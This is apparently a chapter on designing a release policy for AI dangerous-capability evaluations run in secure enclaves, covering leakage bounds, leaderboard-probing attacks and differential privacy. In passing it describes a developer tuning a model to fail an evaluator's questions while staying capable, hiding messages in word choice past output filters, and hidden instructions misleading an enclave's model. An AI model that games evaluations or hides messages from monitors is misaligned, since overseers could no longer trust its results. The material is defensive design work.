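The word "declassify" marks the one expression that the program may reveal. Now suppose someone adds a line that overwrites every salary with the seventh employee's:

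```
h1 := h7;  h2 := h7;  ...  hn := h7
avg := declassify((h1 + h2 + ... + hn) / n)
```

The program still publishes only an average, but the average is now the seventh employee's salary. Sabelfeld and Myers call this a laundering attack. *Decentralized Delimited Release* has an example closer to an AI test, in which the average exam grade is meant to be released but the students' individual grades are not.

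Sabelfeld and Myers's remedy, delimited release, generalizes the rule that two models with the same grade must look identical from outside. If two possible starting states of the computer's memory contain the same public data, and every declassified expression has the same value in both, an observer must see the same output from both.

The expressions take their values from the original memory, before the program has changed anything. Suppose two employees earn 2 and 3 in one case, and 3 and 2 in another. The average is 2.5 in both cases, so a program that only averages the salaries prints 2.5 both times. A program that copies the first salary over the second before averaging prints 2 in one case and 3 in the other, so it fails the condition.

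In the example evaluation, let v1 to v400 record the answers, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The enclave may release only grade(v1 + ... + v400). If B wrote the marking program, it could overwrite all 400 values with a single bit of A's secret weights. The total would be 0 or 400, and the enclave would release the lowest or the highest grade. Both grades are permitted outputs, so catching the theft requires examining the program itself. Sabelfeld and Myers give an automatic check that rejects any program that changes a variable before using it in a declassified expression. The check is stricter than necessary, since it also rejects a harmless program that replaces a secret number with its parity and then releases only the parity.

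Their second example shows why the cuts between grades must stay fixed. A shopping program is allowed to reveal whether an electronic wallet contains enough money for an item, but an attacker who can change the price and ask again can work out the whole balance, one binary digit at a time. If B could move a pass mark between rounds, it could find an unchanged model's exact score, out of 401 possible scores, in nine pass/fail rounds.

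Sabelfeld and Sands point out that the definition of delimited release does not account for how hard it is to reverse a hash. If a policy permits the release of a password's hash, a program that prints the password itself can satisfy the definition, as long as no other password has the same hash. A and B can apply the condition to the grade, but they need a separate argument for their commitments in the result's other fields, because those commitments are secure only because reversing them is infeasible.

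### Choosing the form of the result

More detailed results are generally more useful and more dangerous, but the risk depends on the kind of detail as well as the amount.

| Form | Use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Settles one decision | A small error near the cut reverses the answer |
| Four grades | Chooses between four actions and shows large changes | The same error at three cuts; hides progress within a grade |
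| Exact score | Shows small changes and lets readers calculate the error | Two runs that differ in one question reveal the result for that question |
| Score per category | Shows which skills are dangerous | Small categories reveal single answers |
| Free text | Lets experts judge the answers and notice the unexpected | May contain secrets or hidden messages |
| Internal signals | May uncover abilities that the model's answers conceal | May reveal how the model is built |

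Pass/fail works much like the lights on a warhead detector. Per-category scores would be more useful, because A and B might respond differently to a model that writes malicious software than to one that guesses passwords, but a category with only one question would reveal the result for that question. Statistics offices have the same problem with small groups of people. *Averaging Attacks on TableBuilder* gives an invented table of residents of Redfern, a suburb of Sydney, by age and sex. The table contains two men and one woman in their twenties and nobody else, so the entry for women in their twenties describes one person.

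The usual protection is a minimum group size, which stops the system from reporting on any group smaller than an agreed number. This is necessary but easy to get around. Suppose the system withholds a category because it contains only one question. If B learns that the model passed 231 questions in total, with 130 and 100 in the only other two categories, B can subtract to find that the model passed the withheld question. The minimum also fails when every question in a group has the same result. If the system reports that the model passed none of the ten questions in a group, B knows the result for all ten.

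Adding random noise to the figures protects them less than it seems to if people can query them repeatedly. Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, studied real systems that withhold small counts and add noise within a fixed range to the others. They showed how an attacker could average the noise away and reconstruct the distribution of a sensitive attribute in the data. A and B avoid both problems by releasing one grade for all 400 questions and no breakdown.

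Leaks are hardest to limit when the policy allows free text. A reviewer might notice a response that repeats a secret question or contains dangerous knowledge that A wants to protect, but hidden messages are harder to spot. If a paragraph has 20 places where the writer could use either of two synonyms, it has more than a million versions that mean the same thing to a reader, and a program could choose the version that encodes part of a secret. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway device for AI data centres that processes outgoing data to remove the variation that can hide messages. This is difficult for prose, because rewriting a paragraph into one standard form may also remove what the evaluator wanted to read. A grade avoids the problem if the policy permits only one spelling of each value, without optional spaces or punctuation.

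A drawback of giving up free text is that a marking program will miss anything its rules don't cover, whereas AVERI's staff could notice anything alarming in Gemini's responses.

### A plan that both sides sign

A prototype called auditor-in-a-box lets two parties write their rules in a form a computer can execute. It runs an open-weight language model, one whose weights anyone can download, inside an enclave. The parties first negotiate a plan, an ordered list of steps that check the inputs, then answer the query, then filter the output. Each step is either Python code, which both sides sign word for word, or an instruction to a named language model with written rules it must follow. Both sides sign the whole plan, send their private data encrypted to the enclave, and receive only the outputs the plan assigns to them.

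In the worked example, a user uploads a batch of her own chat messages, and an invented AI company may ask what percentage of the conversations are about work and what percentage are personal. A language model checks the company's query against the agreed rules and rejects requests for anything else. The model then sorts the conversations. Ordinary code scans the result for personal details and enforces a minimum group size of three. After a final check, the company receives the totals. Three is a low minimum, because someone who already knows about two of the three conversations in a group can work out the third.

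For recurring audits, the designers suggest plans that release a single bit, such as one yes or no a week. Simple code at the exit can enforce this limit whatever happens inside the enclave, even if instructions hidden in the data have misled the language model. But the limit controls only how much leaves the enclave, and the one bit released could still be the stolen bit of A's weights, so A and B also need delimited release.

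The prototype also still allows some free text into the public record. A party that thinks the enclave has wrongly flagged its data can appeal, and if the appeal succeeds, a language model adds a few words of explanation to a public record, for example "Corrected a misspelled name." The model has read private data, and a hostile party might be able to influence what it writes. The prototype has not yet faced such a party. In the public demonstration, anyone can sign in as both sides and see each side's data.

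### When the evaluator needs to see inside the model

A grade based on a model's answers can miss capabilities the model has but does not show. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need access to a model's internals to find these latent risks. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send queries and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer) or log-probabilities (which show how likely the model considered each possible next word). White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model.

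Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to help evaluators miss fewer dangerous abilities. They also warn that evaluators can use log-probabilities to infer a model's size and details of its design, such as its hidden dimension (the length of the lists of numbers passed between its layers). Exported activations could reveal the hidden dimension more easily, since an evaluator would only have to count the numbers in one complete list.

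Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed giving evaluators a model's internal signals without its weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* combines an enclave with a standard interface for the signals and a "governed egress pipeline", a controlled output stage meant to limit how much of the model an evaluator could extract. Model owners can choose from three ways to distribute trust between the parties. The enclave technology is ready for use, according to the proposal, but somebody still has to build and test the layer that exposes the signals.

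Part of that work has begun. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe a trial of GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, in enclaves run by their company, Tinfoil. Evaluators would be able to record activations, alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes, and study which parts of the model handle an input, while the output stage restricts and monitors what they export. The recording tool took about a third longer to run in an enclave than outside one, compared with 5–7 per cent longer for ordinary use of a model. Most of the difference came from a slow operating mode that the tool requires, and better software could reduce it.

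The trial shows that evaluators can collect internal signals in an enclave with tolerable overhead. Deciding which signals may leave the enclave is a separate problem. A limit on volume would stop an evaluator from copying hundreds of gigabytes of weights, but the hidden dimension is a single number and would fit within almost any limit. For parties as suspicious as A and B, analysing the signals inside the enclave and releasing only a grade would be safer. However, B could then no longer explore the signals, which is much of the reason for wanting deeper access.

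### The cost of coarse grades

Coarse grades protect secrets, but near a cut they turn a small statistical error into a large practical one. Suppose that A's model would pass 52 per cent of all the questions that B could reasonably have written. B's 400 questions are a sample, and with a true rate p and n independent questions, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.52 × 0.48/400) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

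The cut at 50 per cent is 2 points, or 0.8 standard errors, below the true rate. By the bell-curve approximation, the model will score below the cut and receive the lower grade about 21 per cent of the time. (Counting passes in whole numbers lowers this to just under 20 per cent.) In those cases, the restriction on who can use the model would not apply, although it should. If many of the questions are variants of one another, the error is larger.

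Running the test again on the same questions would not correct an unlucky selection. The policy's two aims conflict here, because B has to keep its file fixed for long periods to prevent tricks, and an unlucky selection continues to affect results until B replaces the file. More questions would help, but only gradually. B would need about 1,700 questions to reduce the chance of the wrong grade for this model to 5 per cent.

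Another remedy is to release "uncertain" when the score is close to the cut. For a model with a true rate of 52 per cent, the chances would be:

| Scores reported as "uncertain" | Wrong (lower) grade | "Uncertain" | Right grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – | 80% |
| 190–210 passes | 3% | 57% | 40% |
| 180–220 passes | 0.2% | 89% | 11% |

The band nearly eliminates wrong grades, but the parties usually get no answer for a model this close to the cut. An "uncertain" result can also reveal more about the score than a grade does, since the narrower band leaves only 21 possible scores, while a grade of 50–74 leaves 100. The parties must also decide how to respond to an uncertain result. If they restrict the model, they have in effect moved the cut down to 190 passes, which they could have done without adding a new value. The band is worth adding only if "uncertain" leads to a different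 action, such as a second test with a fresh and larger set of questions.

A and B have no second set, so they leave out the band and build a margin into the cut instead. If B is worried about models at 55 per cent or above, a cut at 50 will miss a model at 55 only about 2 per cent of the time. The disadvantage for A is that models between 50 and 55 per cent will usually face restrictions they may not need.

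### Recipients, timing and failed runs

With the grades settled, A and B can list the other fields. Only the outcome should depend on the secrets, so both sides should be able to fill in every other field before the run. The round number, the commitments to the two files and the enclave's measurement pass this test, so they reveal nothing new about what happened inside the enclave. The running time, the number of words the model produced and any comment field fail it.

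The choice of recipients determines whether anyone outside the two parties learns the outcome. In the 2026 pilot, only the two parties could be recipients, and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that no score reached the public. That was reasonable for a trial of the technology, but A and B name the public as a recipient from the start, so that neither can hold back a grade it dislikes. This gives up little secrecy, since either side could leak the grade anyway.

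The policy must also prevent selective reporting across rounds. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one leading AI company tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and then published only the best result. A policy that lists only what may be released would allow this, because withholding a result would not violate it. A and B's policy must therefore also require the enclave to release the grade if both files match their commitments and the enclave has marked all 400 answers by the deadline.

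The enclave sends the result at a fixed hour, even if it finishes early, so that nobody can learn the model's speed from the delay. The encrypted message is the same length for all five outcomes, because the cloud operator can see a message's size even if it cannot read the contents.

If anything goes wrong, the enclave sends "no result" at the same hour. It omits any error message, which might leak part of a secret file. Even "no result" can carry information, since B might write a question that crashes only certain kinds of model, and A might build a model that crashes whenever it is doing well on a dangerous test. The policy therefore treats "no result" as a fifth outcome that uses up a round and becomes public like the others. Engineers can look for the fault afterwards with a public model and public questions.

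### A policy for Party A and Party B

**Release policy, version 1**

1. **Purpose.** The grade decides which of four agreed sets of restrictions applies to Party A's model. It describes the model's performance on Party B's 400 questions and does not certify that the model is safe.

2. **Files.** Party A commits to a model file before each round. Party B commits to a file of 400 questions and marking rules before round 1 and may replace the whole file once a year, with 30 days' notice. It may not change single questions.

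3. **Approval.** Both parties approve the code before its first use and each round before it starts. Neither may withdraw its approval once a round has started. Neither sees the outcome before release.

4. **Fields.** A result contains these fields and no others:

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Policy version | 1 |
| Round | Year and a number from 1 to 12 |
| Model | Party A's commitment |
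| Questions | Party B's commitment |
| Software | The enclave's measurement |
| Release time | The time set under rule 7 |
| Outcome | `0-24`, `25-49`, `50-74`, `75-100` or `no result` |

5. **Grades.** The enclave counts passes on all 400 questions. It releases `0-24` for 0–99 passes, `25-49` for 100–199, `50-74` for 200–299 and `75-100` for 300–400. The cuts stay fixed while this version is in force.

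6. **Exit.** Only the release code may send anything derived from either party's file out of the enclave. It never releases responses, questions, exact scores, category scores, internal signals, running times or error messages.

7. **Time.** The enclave releases the outcome at 12:00 UTC on the seventh day after the round starts, even if it finishes earlier.

8. **Recipients.** Party A, Party B and the public receive the same result at the same time.

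9. **Duty to release.** If both files match their commitments and the enclave has marked all 400 answers by the release time, it must release a grade. Otherwise it must release `no result`, without a reason.

10. **Limit.** The parties may run 12 rounds a year. A round that ends in `no result` counts towards the limit. After two such rounds in a row, the parties must complete a rehearsal with a public model and public questions before the next round.

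11. **Erasure.** After release, the enclave erases both files, all responses and all intermediate data, and shuts down.

12. **Changes.** Both parties must approve any change to this policy in writing. A change applies only to rounds that start after both have approved it.

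## Counting what each result reveals, once and over many rounds

Each outcome the enclave releases reveals something to B about A's model and to A about B's questions. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer science, measures such leaks in bits. By its standard bound, a year of outcomes leaks less than 28 bits on average. That is far too little to copy a model or a test, but it can be enough to reveal one important fact. A can influence which fact by changing its model between rounds.

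### Measuring a leak

*An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) defines a secret as something whose value an observer knows only as a probability distribution, called the prior. The observer, who knows how the system works, sees its output and updates the prior to a new distribution, called the posterior. The leak is the difference between what the observer knows before and after seeing the output.

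Suppose B wants to know exactly how many of the 400 questions A's model passes, and considers all 401 possible scores equally likely. Before the round, B's best guess has a 1 in 401 chance of being right. If the enclave releases the grade 50–74, only 100 scores remain possible, and B's chance rises to 1 in 100.

Shannon entropy measures uncertainty as the average number of yes/no questions that an observer needs to find the secret, using the best strategy:

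H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Course slides from Aarhus University (2025) define the leak as the initial uncertainty minus the remaining uncertainty. With Shannon entropy, this is the entropy before the output minus the average entropy after it.

Min-entropy considers an observer who gets only one guess. Write V for the probability that the best single guess is right, which before the output is simply the largest p(x). Min-entropy is −log₂ V, and the min-entropy leakage is

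log₂ (V after / V before),

where "V after" is an average over the possible outputs. Each bit of leakage therefore doubles the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try. In the example, B's chance rises from 1/401 to an average of 4/401, so the grade leaks 2 bits. The Shannon measure gives almost exactly the same figure, because the four grades are almost equally likely.

The two measures rank programs differently when one program leaks a lot on rare occasions. Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, gives an example based on work by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, in which two programs each handle a secret number of 64 binary digits. The first program prints the whole number if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last nine digits. By Shannon's measure, the first program leaks 8.17 bits and the second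 leaks 9, so the second looks slightly worse. By min-entropy, the first leaks 61 bits and the second still leaks 9. An observer of the first program learns the entire secret one time in eight, while an observer of the second always has 55 digits left to guess. Min-entropy is therefore the better measure for a party that would be ruined by one full disclosure.

Both measures depend on the prior, and A and B will never agree on what each of them already suspects. They need a limit that holds for any prior, and counting the possible outputs provides one. A deterministic program with N possible outputs sorts the possible secrets into N groups. Once the observer sees the output, the best guess is the likeliest secret in the matching group. The overall chance of success is therefore a sum of N probabilities, none of them larger than V before:

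V after = Σ (largest p(x) in each group) ≤ N × V before

So the min-entropy leakage is at most log₂ N. The same limit applies to Shannon leakage, which for a deterministic program equals the entropy of the output, and an output with N possible values has entropy of at most log₂ N. The min-entropy argument also works for programs that make random choices, which matters here because many AI models pick their words partly at random.

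The actual leak can be smaller than the limit set by the number of possible outputs. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) includes a calculation with four equally likely secrets, where the output only separates one secret from the other three. There are two possible outputs, so the limit is 1 bit, but the Shannon leakage is 0.81 bits because one output is three times as likely as the other.

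### Bits per round and per year

For the example evaluation, the limits are:

| Released in each round | Possible outcomes | Bits per round | Bits over 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four grades | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| One of four grades or "no result" | 5 | 2.32 | 27.9 |
| Exact score, 0 to 400 | 401 | 8.65 | 103.8 |
| Pass or fail for every question | 2⁴⁰⁰ | up to 400 | up to 4,800 |

Bits add across rounds because the numbers of possible outcomes multiply. Twelve rounds with five possible outcomes each have 5¹², or about 244 million, possible histories, which is log₂(5¹²) ≈ 27.9 bits. The calculation still holds if A chooses each new model after seeing the earlier grades. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that the numbers of possible outputs multiply even when every step depends on earlier results.

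At eight bits a letter, the 28 bits from a year of A and B's monthly grades would encode three and a half letters, and a year of exact scores would encode 13. How often results are released matters as much as the number of possible grades. A yes or no every week adds up to 52 bits a year, nearly twice as much as the monthly grades.

These limits are averages over the possible outcomes, and a surprising outcome reveals more. Suppose B is 85 per cent sure that the grade will be 50–74 and gives each of the other three a 5 per cent chance. The average Shannon leakage is then only 0.85 bits. But if the grade is 75–100, B will consider every model that would earn it 20 times as likely as before, a gain of 4.3 bits. Dwork and colleagues' results cover this case. With probability at least 1 − β, an output with N possible values raises the probability of any particular secret by a factor of at most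 N/β. For a year of outcomes and β = 1 per cent, that is 34.5 bits, so a cautious party should assume that the year's results could leak up to 35 bits rather than 28.

### One bit can be the whole secret

A file's size has little to do with how hard it is to guess the important part. Alvim and colleagues point out that putting a thousand zeros in front of a password does not necessarily make it safer.

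Suppose A has found an unpublished flaw in a common internet router and wants to know whether B knows about it. If B does, one of its 400 questions probably concerns the flaw. A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such a question exists, so learning the answer gives A exactly one bit. That bit could matter more to A than hundreds of bits about how B worded the other questions. The output count doesn't protect B here, because it limits A's chance of guessing correctly to five times what it was before the round, and five times 50 per cent is more than 100 per cent. It protects well against guesses that were very unlikely to be right before the round, such as a guess at the exact text of a question.

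Alvim and colleagues deal with this by letting the analyst specify what the observer wants. A gain function g(w, x) gives the observer's benefit from taking action w when the secret is x. The threat is then the best benefit the observer can expect:

V_g = max over w of Σ p(x) g(w, x)

The action can be a guess at the whole secret, part of it, its approximate value or some property of it. If no guess carries a penalty, the argument from counting outputs still applies, so an output with N possible values raises V_g at most N-fold.

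A gain function would be awkward to negotiate, since each party would have to tell the other which facts it most wants to hide. Each should instead do this calculation privately and act on it before the run. B should leave out any question whose existence must stay secret, because limiting the number of bits released cannot protect it.

### Learning from changes between rounds

A can use repeated rounds to learn a particular fact about B's file. Suppose the enclave released exact scores. A submits its model, which passes 231 questions, and next month submits a copy edited to fail every question about email servers. If the copy passes 211, A knows that B's file contains at least 20 questions about email servers, because B's questions have not changed and the whole difference comes from A's edit.

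With grades, both versions would get 50–74, so A would learn much less. To detect a loss of 20 passes, A would first have to weaken its model until its score was just above a grade cutoff. Finding the model's score among the 100 possible scores in a grade would take about seven of A's 12 rounds, even if A could weaken the model by exact amounts.

A can learn from its grades without intending any of this. If A keeps the changes that lead to a better result and drops the others, it gradually adapts the model to these 400 questions. In most tests, developers want high scores, and their models end up looking more skilled than they are. Here A wants a low grade, so its models may come to fail B's particular questions while remaining good at breaking into networks.

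Deliberate probing can reveal every label in a test set. On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, contestants typically predict labels for a set of test items and see a score for each attempt. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill (2017) recovered all 512 labels in a cervical-cancer screening contest without training a program to read the scans. For each scan, contestants submitted a probability for each of three possible labels. The score, called log-loss, was the average of −ln p, where p was the probability the contestant had given to the correct label.

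Whitehill chose probabilities for six items at a time so that each of the 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations of labels would produce a recognisably different score. He could then work out all six labels from one score. After 98 rounds he had a perfect score and ranked fourth among 848 contestants. When the organisers ranked everyone on a larger set of items, he fell to 225th.

If the three labels are equally likely, 512 of them contain 811 bits, so Whitehill extracted about 8.3 bits per score, close to the 8.65 bits that an exact score reveals in the example evaluation. At 2 bits per grade, extracting 811 bits would take more than 400 rounds, or about 34 years at A and B's pace.

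More precise scores make the attack faster. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) shows that one score with unlimited precision is enough to recover every label. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) extends this result to many other scoring formulas and to scores with any amount of added noise. A score with unlimited digits has unlimited possible values, so log₂ N sets no limit on what it can reveal. An output schema with five permitted values rules out such scores.

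Party A also has a harder task than Whitehill did. Kaggle contestants can download the test items and choose an answer for each one, but A never sees B's questions and so cannot do this. However, its model reads the questions inside the enclave and can follow a rule, such as answering incorrectly whenever a question mentions email. A can therefore learn roughly how many questions have a feature it thought of in advance, but not their wording.

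*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires even less knowledge. A contestant submits random yes/no answers many times, keeps the attempts that scored above half, and combines them by majority vote. With k attempts on n items, the combined answers score above 50 per cent by an amount proportional to √(k/n), although they involve no skill. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the attack produced a misleadingly good score on the 4,000 labels used for the leaderboard, while accuracy on 8,000 other labels stayed at about half.

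In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) carried out a similar attack on tests of language models. They submitted routers, small programs that send each prompt to one of two language models at random, and combined them by majority vote. A router only has to read each prompt as it arrives, so A could submit one without having seen B's file. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, the final router's score on the reused test differed from its score on held-out questions by about 4 points at the 90th percentile of trials, averaged over four benchmarks. When the leaderboard also revealed results by task, the gap was about 8 points. The attacks took 2,048 submissions for one benchmark and 32,768 for each of the others.

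Ordinary reuse seems to do less damage. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting, but heavy use is still a concern. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), ARC Prize, which runs an abstract-puzzle contest for AI systems, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and its organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. At 12 rounds a year, A and B would need more than 800 years to release that many grades, so they have less to fear from gradual overfitting than from a deliberate attempt to learn one fact.

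### Fewer rounds and fresh questions

The simplest defence is to run fewer rounds. Each round A and B cut divides the number of possible histories by five. Four rounds a year would leak at most 9.3 bits, but a dangerous model could go untested for three months.

Another defence is to use new questions every time. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) applies this strictly to AI agents that do research. Once results on held-out data influence a revision, that revision needs a fresh held-out test. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that developers must freeze each candidate before anyone collects the new test data.

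A short calculation shows how much fresh questions help. If A chose its model without any information about B's file, and B's questions are a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality applies:

P(the score is off by more than τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nτ²)

With n = 400, the score is within 6.8 percentage points of the model's true pass rate with at least 95 per cent probability. By the twelfth round on the same file, A's choice of model may depend on any of 5¹¹ (about 49 million) possible histories. Multiplying the probability of error by that number widens the guaranteed margin to 16 points. If the enclave had released exact scores, the margin would be 29 points, making the guarantee nearly worthless. With fresh questions each round, the margin stays at 6.8 points. These are worst-case figures, and an honest developer's scores would be more accurate.

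If B could replace its file every month, it could write each month's questions in response to the last grade, so the policy lets B replace the file only once a year. B could still provide new questions each month without this risk by committing to 4,800 questions at the start of the year. The enclave would draw 400 unused ones each month, using random numbers that both parties had contributed to, so neither side could adapt the questions to earlier results. But B would need 12 times as many expert-written questions, and good questions about network attacks take a long time to write, so A and B keep one file for the year.

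### Releasing only what is new

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder mechanism to keep a fixed test reliable through more submissions. If a new score beats the best one announced so far by more than a set margin, the Ladder announces the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Someone who submits many small random changes therefore keeps seeing the same score and learns almost nothing from it.

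The proof again counts histories. If the margin is 5 points, the best score can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions there are, which limits the number of possible histories. The error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error under the random attack grows with the square root. Blum and Hardt also tried a version that sets the margin automatically, at roughly one standard error of the difference between two submissions. On 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system.

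For A and B, a Ladder would announce a grade only when it was higher than all earlier ones. Twelve rounds would then have 455 possible histories instead of 4¹², which reduces the leak from 24 bits to 8.8. Because a run can fail in any round, including "No result" raises the number of histories to 393,216, or 18.6 bits, and more than half of those bits come from failed runs.

The Ladder also does not suit their agreement. If A replaced a dangerous model with a weaker one, the Ladder would keep reporting the old grade, so A could never show that it no longer needed the restrictions. The Ladder would suit an agreement about the most capable model A had ever built.

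The Ladder has two further limits. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items needed to keep it accurate grows with the number of accounts one participant controls. Allouah and Duchi showed that the Ladder's advantage can disappear when a test has several categories. A submission that sets no overall record may still be the best under some weighting of the categories, so there is more to announce. The number of test items needed grows exponentially with the number of categories, until it reaches the square-root growth that the Ladder was meant to avoid. This is another reason for A and B to release a single grade.

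Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, takes a different approach. The developer has a practice set and the evaluator has a hidden one. For each query, Thresholdout does the following:

1. It compares the results on the practice set and the hidden set.
2. If the difference is below a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the practice result, which tells the developer only that the two roughly agree.
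3. If the difference is larger, it returns the hidden result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

An honest developer who is not overfitting uses very little of the budget. But even with a budget of one, the theorem behind the method requires more than a million hidden questions to guarantee that 12 answers stay within 10 points with 95 per cent probability. B's 400 questions are far too few for this guarantee, though the method may do better in practice.

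A and B could still borrow the idea of counting only surprises. They could agree on an expected grade for round 1 and then expect each grade to repeat the last. If they stopped testing after the second change, counting "no result" as a change, a year would have at most 1,105 possible histories, or 10.1 bits. The drawback is that a model whose grade changed twice by April would go untested until B had a new file.

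*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same counting to AI systems that improve themselves. Its method, REUSE, tests proposed changes on a fixed set and reveals only which change, if any, it accepts. It divides the permitted probability of error among all possible histories of decisions, so it demands stronger evidence in later rounds. In experiments, a language model spent 200 rounds proposing changes to a program that classifies forest cover. With other methods, up to 20.7 per cent of accepted changes were not real improvements. Every change accepted by REUSE was a real improvement, and the final programs performed within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. The test sets had 2,000 or 10,000 items, at least five times as many as B's. REUSE limits the probability of accepting a false improvement, but it does not stop a developer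 from using the decisions to learn a fact about the test.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy protects single items, which counting outputs cannot do. A release method is ε-differentially private if, for any two question files Q and Q′ that differ in one question, and for every possible output,

P(output given Q) ≤ e^ε × P(output given Q′).

When ε is small, every outcome is almost as likely with the question as without it, so the outcome reveals little about whether the question was included. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) introduced the idea of using this property to keep repeated tests valid.

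The usual method adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and makes large values exponentially rare. The noise needs a scale equal to the largest effect that one question can have, divided by ε. Changing one of 400 questions changes the score by at most 1/400, or 0.25 percentage points. With ε = 0.1, the scale is

0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5 percentage points,

or ten passes, and this is also the average size of the noise. The release code would add the noise to the score and then convert the result to a grade. The conversion does not weaken the guarantee, because nothing computed from a private result alone can reveal more than the result did.

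Over several rounds, the values of ε add up, so 12 rounds cost 1.2. Suppose A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that one particular question in B's file is about the router flaw, rather than about something harmless. After one round, A can be at most 52.5 per cent sure, and after a year at most 77 per cent. (Dwork and colleagues also give a more elaborate formula for combining rounds, which allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability. If that probability is one in a million, the formula improves on simple addition only from about 35 rounds onward.)

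The privacy guarantee covers one question and weakens quickly as the group of questions grows. If 20 questions are about email servers, the factor for a single round is e² ≈ 7.4, and over a year it is e²⁴, which is no protection. For the whole file of 400 questions, the guarantee allows up to 57.7 bits of leakage per round, while the output count limits leakage to 2.32 bits. The two limits complement each other because a one-bit output can reveal everything about one question, and a long, noisy output can reveal a great deal about the whole file.

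Noise gives A's model even less protection. It stops B from learning the answer to one real question by hiding it among 399 with known results, because a difference of one pass is too small to detect under noise of ten. But B could submit the real question 400 times with slight changes in wording, and the model would pass or fail nearly all of them, a difference much larger than the noise. Noise that hides one answer also does not hide the model as a whole, because two models can give different answers to all 400 questions.

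The calculation assumes that changing one question affects only one answer. If the model retained earlier questions, changing one could change all 400 answers. The noise would then need a scale of 1,000 percentage points, making the grade useless. The enclave must therefore restart the model for every question.

The noise makes the grades considerably less accurate. For a model with a true pass rate of 52 per cent, it raises the chance of too low a grade from about 21 per cent to about 30 per cent. A party could also average the noise away by testing the same pair of files many times. Because there are only five possible outcomes and 12 rounds, A and B decide not to add noise. B must therefore keep its most sensitive questions out of the file, and A accepts some risk that B will learn how A's model answers a particular question.

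### A leakage budget for each side

A and B need separate budgets because their secrets last for different lengths of time. Every outcome depends on both files, so each round the parties count the full 2.32 bits, rounded up to 2.33, against both budgets.

B's budget applies to one question file and ends when B retires that file. Twelve rounds use 27.96 bits, so a limit of 28 bits allows one year of monthly tests. If B also uses the file to test other companies' models, those rounds must count towards the same limit, because the companies could pool what they learn. A replacement file starts a new budget only if its questions are new. If B copies half of the old file into it, what A learned about that half still applies.

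A's budget has to last longer. When A trains a new version from an existing model, the two share much of their design and many of their weights, so what B learned about the old version still helps with the new one. The budget therefore covers the whole family of models that started from the same weights. A limit of 84 bits allows 36 rounds, or three years. The parties record the totals like this:

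| Round | Outcome | Question file (limit 28 bits) | Model family (limit 84 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, round 1 | `25-49` | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Year 1, round 2 | `no result` | 4.66 | 4.66 |
| Year 1, round 12 | `50-74` | 27.96 | 27.96 |
| Year 2, round 1, new questions | `50-74` | 2.33 | 30.29 |

They count each round when it starts, so that nobody can gain an uncounted round by making the enclave crash. Rehearsals with a public model and public questions do not count. The record covers only the outcomes that the policy permits, not what a party reveals in other ways, such as by refusing to approve a round.

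The enclave cannot keep a running total of what the results have revealed, because it erases everything after each round. If it read the total from a file on the operator's disk, the operator could restore an older copy of the file and run extra rounds. Both parties should work out the total from the published outcomes before they approve a new round.

Running out of budget must not help either side. A could use up all 12 rounds on weak models by March and then train a strong one with no tests left, or it could insist on a small budget for its model family so as to escape testing early. A and B therefore add a rule to the policy before they sign it:

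13. **Leakage budget.** Each round charges 2.33 bits to the question file and 2.33 bits to the model family when it starts. The limits are 28 bits for a question file and 84 bits for a model family. The parties may start at most one round in a calendar month. When a question file reaches its limit, Party B must replace it before the next round. When a model family reaches its limit, the restrictions for the top grade apply to every new version until both parties agree on a higher limit.

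## Building and verifying the code that releases the result

A and B wrote their 13 rules in English, and someone now has to turn them into software. An enclave that runs a large AI model contains too much code for either party to check in full, from the operating system to the mathematical libraries. Checking becomes manageable if nearly all of that code is unable to send anything out of the enclave, because A and B can then concentrate on the small program that releases the result.

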